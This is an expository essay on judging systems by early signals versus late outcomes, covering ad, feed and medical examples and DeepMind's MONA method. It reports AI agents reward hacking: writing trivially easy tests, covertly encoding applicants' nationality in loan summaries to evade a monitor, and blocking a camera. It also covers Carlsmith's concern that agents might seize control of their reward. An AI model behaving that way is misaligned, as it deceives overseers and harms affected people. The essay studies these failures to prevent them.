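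Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of early signals that have predicted late outcomes well in several studies. That makes sense for job training, which governments have run for decades, but a new AI product has no such history.

### Google's advertising experiments

Google collected the history it needed for a narrower question, how showing more ads beside search results affects clicks over time. More ads bring more clicks immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. If extra ads raise clicks by 10 percent and users then become 12 percent less likely to click on any given ad, clicks end up at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of their original level, a loss of about 3 percent.

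A long experiment alone cannot separate these two effects. On any given day, the groups differ in both how many ads they see and what they have learned, and seasons and other changes to the site can easily outweigh the effect of learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two solutions in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

The simpler experiment ends with a period when both groups see the same ads. If the people who previously saw more ads now click less than the other group, they must have learned to do so earlier. But researchers get no results until the treatment ends, which may take months.

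The other solution gives results every day. Google uses cookies, small files that a website stores on a browser, to recognise a fixed set of browsers and show them extra ads every day for months. Each day, it also draws a new random set from its ordinary users and shows them extra ads for that day only. Both sets see the same kind of page that day, so a difference in how often they click reflects what the first set has learned.

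In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) examine ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. It rose when the ads were good and fell when they were poor. The researchers measured ad quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it leads to. They built a model that predicts the long-term effect from these two measures, both of which can be taken quickly.

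In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of ads on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years and reported that both users and the business benefited.

Google's case was unusually favourable. Users' learning took months rather than decades, and it reduced Google's own income, so the company had a strong reason to look for it. Even so, the model was based on few data points, because each required a study of about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues also note that experiments on users cannot show how advertisers or other websites respond.

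### How often the early answer is wrong

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Most participants thought that effects seldom switch between good and bad after a short experiment ends.

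Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with 63-day results for 1,098 variants in 200 Netflix tests. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time, though always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right about 79 percent of the time. The predictions identified only 65 percent of the variants that deserved a launch, and 79 percent of the variants they picked did deserve one. None of the variants picked turned out clearly harmful. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 50 percent more tests, because short tests free up capacity.

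The exceptions are more relevant to reward exploits, because they often involve the quality of content. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of its quality rules, leaving out those against clickbait and pages made mainly to show ads. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A one-month test would have given Facebook good evidence for dropping the rules. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

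Participants said that changes to a social media ranking take about a month to show half of their eventual effect on daily use. If the effect follows the kind of curve Google observed, a seven-day test would catch about 15 percent of it (1 − 0.5^(7/30)). The music service Pandora found that the effects of extra ads could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months. It also compared predictions from ordinary usage records with the results of its 21-month experiment, and some of the predictions had the wrong sign.

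Nobody knows how rare reversals are. Workshop participants thought published examples make them seem more common than they are, since a reversal makes a better story. But teams usually stop experiments that look bad early, and long holdouts are expensive, so companies reserve them for their most important changes. The participants concluded that there is "no substitute" for a well-run long experiment, even when the goal is only to check a surrogate.

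Participants were also talking mostly about business outcomes such as daily users, but holdouts can measure other things. Collis, in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, used a group of Facebook users whom the company had kept free of ads for years. The study used a method that gives people a reason to answer truthfully, and in a representative sample of 53,083 people, users with and without ads valued Facebook about equally. Either the ads annoyed users very little, or benefits such as finding useful products offset the annoyance. This is good evidence about what users notice, but asking users how much they value a service can't measure harm they don't notice, even in a holdout followed for nine years.

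### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Google used early signals to judge changes to its system. Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, also trains its recommendation system on them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes this training, which aims to keep users coming back. Return visits are hard to train on directly because they come late and it is unclear which of many recommendations caused them.

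The researchers first looked for behaviour that predicts a return to Pinterest. They took people who had used it on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and counted a success if someone used it on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4 percent did. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of cases scored a future success above a future failure 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

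Some popular measures were misleading. After the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had been shown, people who clicked a lot or looked briefly at many topics were less likely to return, although they had seemed more likely to before the adjustment. People who saved images or explored a topic in depth were still more likely to return.

Pinterest then built three rewards. The main one gives a recommendation credit for what the user does later in the same session, with less credit for later actions:

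credit = *v*₁ + γ*v*₂ + γ²*v*₃ + …

Here *v*₁ is the value of the user's first subsequent action, and γ is at most 1. If a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a save three actions later earns the recommendation 0.81. Another reward penalises images that people open and abandon almost at once, and the last favours images outside a user's usual interests. In tests on the home feed lasting three to four weeks, with 1.5 percent of traffic, the rewards had these effects:

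| Added reward | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity later in the session | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned images | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

These gains are small but apply to a very large service. The first column deserves some caution because a session counts as successful if the user takes an action such as a save or a download, and similar actions earn the reward. The 0.1 percent rise in weekly users is better evidence that people came back.

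Pinterest's penalty also shows the value of continuing to measure after early results look good. The first version treated any image abandoned within one second as a bad recommendation, and overall results on the home feed improved. Longer measurement showed that less regular users were using Pinterest less. The researchers found that half a second was a better limit for these users, and the corrected version had positive trends for both regular and less regular users.

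Pinterest is still predicting retention rather than users' welfare. A user who returns because the site helped them plan a kitchen gets the same label as one who returns because they can't stop scrolling. The outcome is also not very late, since the screening model looked only two weeks ahead. Pinterest has moved its reward closer to the company's long-term goals, which may differ from what its users want.

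### When the signal improves and the outcome worsens

A well-known failure of an early signal comes from medicine. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. Drugs that suppress the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and in 1,727 of them one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking their drug or to take a placebo. The treatment had therefore worked for everyone in the comparison, judging by the early signal. *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of 10 months, 7.7 percent of the patients taking either of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, had died, compared with 3.0 percent of those taking a placebo. The researchers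 stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected some to die anyway, and could not have recognised that the drug caused one more death. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), also found no difference in most nonfatal problems, such as fainting and repeat heart attacks, so doctors could not have used these as a warning. The researchers did not know how the drugs killed people.

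Surrogacy, as Athey and colleagues use the term, failed because among patients whose extra beats had stopped, those on the drugs died more often. More data on extra beats would not have helped, because the drugs caused harm in another way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes similar failures, in which fluoride made bones denser but led to more fractures, and hormone therapy after menopause improved cholesterol readings but increased heart attacks.

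Average viewing can also rise while a service loses subscribers. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that strongly appeals to loyal subscribers and slightly annoys those who are close to leaving. Suppose 900 loyal subscribers each watch 10 more minutes a day and 100 who are close to leaving each watch 5 fewer. Average viewing rises by 8.5 minutes, but the service loses subscribers because only the second group was likely to cancel.

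Nobody in these examples was trying to manipulate the signal. An early signal becomes a worse predictor once people, or a training algorithm, start trying to raise it. A participant in the workshop on long-term evaluation gave an example. Suppose that users who are active seven days after a change are usually still active after 60 days. A team rewarded for day-seven activity could send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-seven activity would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity, because in the past people had come back on day seven on their own.

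Predictions from early signals can overstate late gains even when nothing exploits them. Suppose a company tries many changes, and the prediction errors vary as much as the true effects. If both follow bell curves centered on zero, a change predicted to gain 4 points will gain only 2 on average, because the changes with the highest predictions tend to have lucky errors. A training algorithm tries far more variations than any team could and keeps whatever scores well, including variations that score well only because of prediction errors. Combining several signals doesn't make exploiting the predictions impossible, but it does make it harder, since a clickbait ad may win a click but not time on the advertiser's site.

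### AI forecasts and AI review

AI models could provide early signals by forecasting what will happen to users or by reading every conversation and flagging those that look harmful. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies adjusting a chatbot may face the same problem as companies adjusting a feed.

Pinterest's screening model had a 70 percent chance of correctly ranking a person who became a regular user above one who didn't. That was good enough for choosing which signals to test, but it is much less useful for judging individuals. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves, only about 11 percent of the people in the top tenth of scores would have become regular users, compared with 4 percent overall.

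Language models can forecast more complicated events, but a plausible forecast may be inaccurate. Liang and colleagues, for example, did not check their simulated customer against what real buyers found months later. Even a sensible measure can predict poorly, as erosion did for agents' code.

When serious harm is rare, reviewing every transcript can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, one in 10,000 contains seriously harmful advice, and an AI reviewer flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Each day it flags 9,000 harmful conversations and about a million harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Human staff could not check every flag.

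The same reviewer could still be a good early signal of change. If a new version of the chatbot doubled the rate of harmful advice, flags would rise by about 8,900 a day. Chance alone would typically make two days differ by about 1,400, so the company would see the increase within a day. This works only if the reviewer's false alarm rate stays the same. That is the comparability assumption again, and every new model puts it in doubt. If the new version writes in a slightly different style and the false alarm rate rises from 1 percent to 1.01 percent, the company will see about 10,000 extra flags a day and may conclude that the chatbot has become dangerous. A similar fall in the rate would hide a real increase in harmful advice.

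Such reviewers are increasingly used, but evidence on their accuracy is limited. They had a mixed record after the Hugging Face attack, where they only had to find misconduct already in the logs. Predicting harm from a conversation is harder, because the reviewer has to guess whether the user will resign, stop taking a medicine or ignore the advice, and the transcript may contain no sign of which.

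A company could test how well its reviewer predicts late outcomes. It could have the reviewer score the conversations of 20,000 consenting users, ask those users a year later what they did and how it turned out, and compare their answers with the scores. By then the company would probably have replaced the chatbot, so the test would measure how well the reviewer judged the old model, and the company would have to assume that it judges the new one equally well.

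## Longer episodes, or approval given in advance

Because an early signal can mislead, a developer might instead reward a system for the later outcome. Suppose a company scores each chatbot conversation a year later, according to how the user's plans turned out. Training will then discourage advice that goes wrong within the year. It will also teach the chatbot to plan a year ahead, and the company may not want some of the chatbot's high-scoring plans.

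Carlsmith considers training on episodes that last a month. An agent that wants only reward would then have a reason to join an effort to seize control of the reward process, if the effort increased its reward within the month. Very few such efforts could do that in five minutes.

Even then, training gives the agent no direct reason to care about anything beyond the month. But Carlsmith suspects that long episodes make goals with no time limit somewhat more likely, because the agent gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and learns to predict them better. He admits he can't fully justify this intuition.

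### What waiting costs

Carlsmith also points out a practical problem. A company that wants a model to maximise its profit over the next year could let the model act, wait a year, reward it according to the profit and start again, but "there isn't enough time" to do this over and over.

A short training run might make 500 updates. If each update had to wait for a month-long episode to finish, the run would take almost 42 years. Running thousands of episodes at once makes each update more reliable but doesn't shorten the wait. Developers can also start new episodes every day and update the agent daily, but each update would then be based on what the agent did 30 updates earlier.

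A long episode also makes it harder to tell which action earned the reward, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a month, each equally likely to be good or bad, and its reward is the number of good ones. For any one decision, the other 999 give the total a variance of about 250 (999 × 0.25). To learn which of two options is better for that decision, the sample-size rule used earlier for feeds requires about 4,000 episodes with each option (16 × 250 ÷ 1²). If someone scored each decision separately, one try of each option would be enough. The same 8,000 episodes provide evidence about all 1,000 decisions, but real outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent.

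If an outcome takes a year to appear, the company may have already retired the model that produced it. The reward can then only train a successor, which may behave differently.

### Rewarding each step by itself

Developers can instead make training more short-sighted and rely on people to judge long-term effects. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method from Google DeepMind, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The reward for each step combines its immediate reward with an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, and no reward flows back from later steps.

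A step might be one turn of a conversation or one move in a game. In situation *s*ᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* that maximises:

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + expected value of (γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … to the end of the episode)

MONA looks for the action that maximises:

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + approval(*s*ᵢ, *a*)

Here *r* is the immediate reward and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The sum of later rewards gives an ordinary agent a reason to set something up now and benefit from it later. MONA replaces that sum with the overseer's approval. In Carlsmith's terms, this shortens the incentivized episode to a single step.

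Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, such as disabling an alarm and then stealing. Under MONA, the theft doesn't increase the reward for disabling the alarm, so that step has to earn approval on its own. The overseer doesn't need to understand the plan. David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained on AXRP in 2025 that a set-up step usually looks odd, and that training will not favour it if the overseer rates it even slightly below a sensible step.

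The researchers prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, as a flattering chatbot misleads its raters. The proof covers only incentives, so an agent could still stumble on a harmful set-up step that happens to look good, or carry over a bad habit from earlier training.

### Code, loans and a blocked camera

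The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. They gave both methods the same rewards, so the only difference was whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the first environment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second, fixed copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1, with instructions to check only whether they were valid and correct. The program's score was mainly the share of those tests that it passed, so the agent could cheat by writing correct tests that were far too easy.

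After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were cheating heavily. One, asked for a program to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorts. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward than the MONA agents but wrote programs that did worse on a separate set of good tests.

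Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why MONA agents did not write easy tests too, since easy tests are just as correct. Lindner replied that the grader probably preferred thorough tests despite its instructions, and that the researchers hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. The result may therefore depend on the overseer at least mildly preferring good tests. The researchers had also told the model it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, so that training would have something to improve. In early versions of the experiment, the model was so unlikely to cheat that both methods produced honest agents.

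MONA did not stop agents from writing programs that simply listed the expected answer to each test, because that trick takes only one step. The researchers discouraged it with a small penalty for long programs.

In the second environment, the agent read a loan application, summarised it without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then used only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers set the correct answers to match the applicant's nationality every time and cash flow 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

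MONA agents scored about 0.4, and ordinary agents scored higher. The monitor caught almost nothing, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that their decisions depended on nationality, while the MONA agents' scores stayed about the same. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. One agent, for example, raised more doubts in its summary of an English applicant than in its summary of a Welsh applicant with identical finances.

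The monitor did not cause this secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agents still avoided mentioning it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. It can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then delivering both. The overseer's approval was based on a calculation of how well an agent behaving as intended would do from each position.

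*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from data that DeepMind released and adds a small trial in which a program learned to act as the overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

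The first two rows confirm what DeepMind's data show but do not come from a new training run. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent mostly failed to deliver even one box, so it had little chance to cheat with a second. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his trials were single runs. More training might have made the agent competent or taught it to cheat.

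Farquhar and colleagues also started one agent from a policy that always cheated, and MONA trained the cheating away. So MONA can remove a multi-step exploit that an agent already uses, at least in this grid. The evidence for language models comes from episodes of only two steps. The researchers also tried an auction with several agents, but the results were inconclusive.

### Choosing how far the overseer looks ahead

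Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best possible policy if the overseer's approval predicted later rewards perfectly, and that the agent would do at least as well as a human expert if the approval reflected what that expert could achieve from each position. But real overseers make mistakes. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the grid, agents that optimised one step at a time did the task less reliably. Optimising over several steps restored their performance, but optimising over too many brought the cheating back. Agents could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer would not know in advance how many steps an unknown exploit takes.

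Some of the lost performance may come from brilliant actions whose value nobody recognises. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of move 37 in the second game, which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would struggle to learn such a move. Filan disagreed that this example showed much of a loss, because Lee took the move seriously when he saw it. He suggested training a Go program with approval from the equivalent of a strong amateur, to see how far it could surpass its overseer. This would be a useful test because Go has an exact score, so researchers could measure how much performance is lost by relying on approval.

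Lindner is optimistic because people can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had themselves. When he advises students, he finds it much easier to judge research proposals than to write them. But an overseer who judges each action of a long task has far more work than one who judges the finished product. Developers would probably have to give much of that work to AI reviewers, which also make mistakes.

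Basing approval on what actually happens can bring the exploit back, because it lets the later result back into the reward. In the loan experiment, the researchers approved each summary according to how well a fixed copy of the model decided from it. The agents learned to signal nationality to the copy, and decisions depended on nationality again.

They therefore rank overseers by how much their approval depends on outcomes. The safest overseer imagines taking over the task and asks whether the agent's step would help them finish it. The next safest judges how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. A prediction market, where traders bet on the result, is riskier because traders who noticed the hidden signal in a loan summary would correctly forecast a high score. The last option, rewarding the observed outcome, is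 ordinary reinforcement learning.

Filan concluded from this that approval works if the overseer foresees both the good result and the bad way in which the agent will get it, or neither, but fails if the overseer foresees only the good result. Lindner doubted that a person thinking a plan through would often foresee only the good result, but agreed that this could happen with a prediction market.

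For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues prefer approval in advance to simulated hindsight, which Liang and colleagues used to train their shop chatbots. But the two methods address different problems. The shop chatbots misled customers within the conversation, and a MONA agent would still have a reason to do the same if the customer's immediate opinion served as the approval.

### Harm that no overseer foresees

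The factory example shows which harms each kind of reward can prevent. As before, skipping maintenance costs the company 5 next year, and dumping waste costs people downstream 6. Suppose the manager can also lock customers into contracts they will regret. The contracts reduce this month's profit from 10 to 9, bring the company 4 next year, and cost the customers 6.

| What determines the reward | Careful month | Skip maintenance | Dump waste | Tie customers in |
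|---|---|---|---|---|
| This month's profit | 10 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| Profit up to the end of next year | 10 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| This month's profit, plus approval by an overseer who foresees nothing | 10 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| The same, but the overseer foresees only the company's profit | 10 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| The same, but the overseer foresees all the effects and counts everyone | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A longer episode protects the machines but not the river, and it rewards trapping customers. Approval given in advance can protect all three, but only if the overseer knows and cares about the harm.

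An overseer who foresees nothing gives the same rewards as this month's profit alone, so the manager has no reason to write the contracts, even though nobody realises they are harmful. MONA therefore protects against unforeseen harm that an agent would have to set up for a later reward, but not against unforeseen harm that comes with an immediate gain. Most of the harms described so far are of the second kind. Tangled code can pass its tests today, an insult draws comments within minutes, and flattery earns a good rating at the end of the conversation. Approval in advance would not have prevented the harm from the drugs given to heart patients to suppress extra beats, because the doctors would have approved every dose.

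Heath suggests trying MONA on content feeds and trading. In feeds, it should remove any incentive to change users' tastes so that they click more later, but a ranker could still gain by promoting an angry post that draws comments immediately. A trader who sells insurance against a crash gets the premium immediately, so shortening the horizon wouldn't make the strategy less attractive. An overseer would have to examine the strategy and disapprove of it.

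Carlsmith raises another difficulty with judging short-term behaviour by its likely long-term results. A supervisor might see that a model's actions will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether they will also do a lot of damage to other people. A reward based on the actual results after three years could account for the damage, if someone measured it. Carlsmith also worries that training on predicted results could instil unintended long-term goals, and the length of the episode would not limit how far ahead those goals reached. MONA restricts the plans that training reinforces, but it does not stop an agent from thinking about the distant future.

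Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers first improve monitoring, rather than use MONA, for the systems of 2025. They thought monitoring would probably stop being enough as systems became more capable. We can't tell from the attack on Hugging Face a year later whether they were right, because OpenAI had not run its monitors on those tests.

### Relabelling old episodes

A developer can also reward an episode immediately and correct the reward later, which is called relabelling. Suppose the user who resigned on a chatbot's advice rated the conversation 5 out of 5, then reports a year later that resigning was a mistake. The developer changes the 5 to a 1 in the saved record and trains the current chatbot on the corrected records.

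Relabelling can penalize harm that no overseer foresaw, as long as somebody eventually observes it. In the factory, the reward for a month of skipped maintenance would fall from 12 to 7 once the repair bill arrived. But the correction comes only after the damage, and the training algorithm doesn't change the program until the corrected reward arrives. A program that has not already learned to expect corrections will keep doing harm until then, whereas a banker who knows that the bank may cancel a deferred bonus has a reason to behave well from the first day.

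The corrected label may also be wrong. The user who resigned might have been just as unhappy in the old job. If advice makes people's lives only slightly worse on average, one person's report is almost no evidence of the harm, and some users will not reply. The records also cover only what the old model did, so they may contain little information about its successor's new habits.

Relabelling does not avoid the problem with long episodes. If updates depend on what users report after a year, the incentivized episode lasts a year, and training favours whatever makes those reports good. That includes good advice, but also advice with faults that take more than a year to appear or that users never discover. But training is also slow to find such tricks, because a model trained on fixed records can learn only from tricks that an earlier model happened to use, and labels for anything new take another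 year.

Late outcomes might be more useful for teaching the overseer than for rewarding the agent. A factory owner who has traced breakdowns to skipped maintenance can disapprove as soon as someone skips it again. Developers could likewise study the episodes that ended badly, work out why, and change what the overseer approves of.

If developers retrained an automated overseer directly on late outcomes, however, a trick that made outcomes look good would win approval in the next round. Developers could limit this by lowering approval after a bad outcome even when nobody can explain it, and raising approval after a good outcome only when somebody can explain it. Doctors, for example, could stop prescribing the heart drugs without knowing how they killed people. This rule would still favour an agent whose harm never reached the records, and it would reject some good ideas that nobody yet understands.
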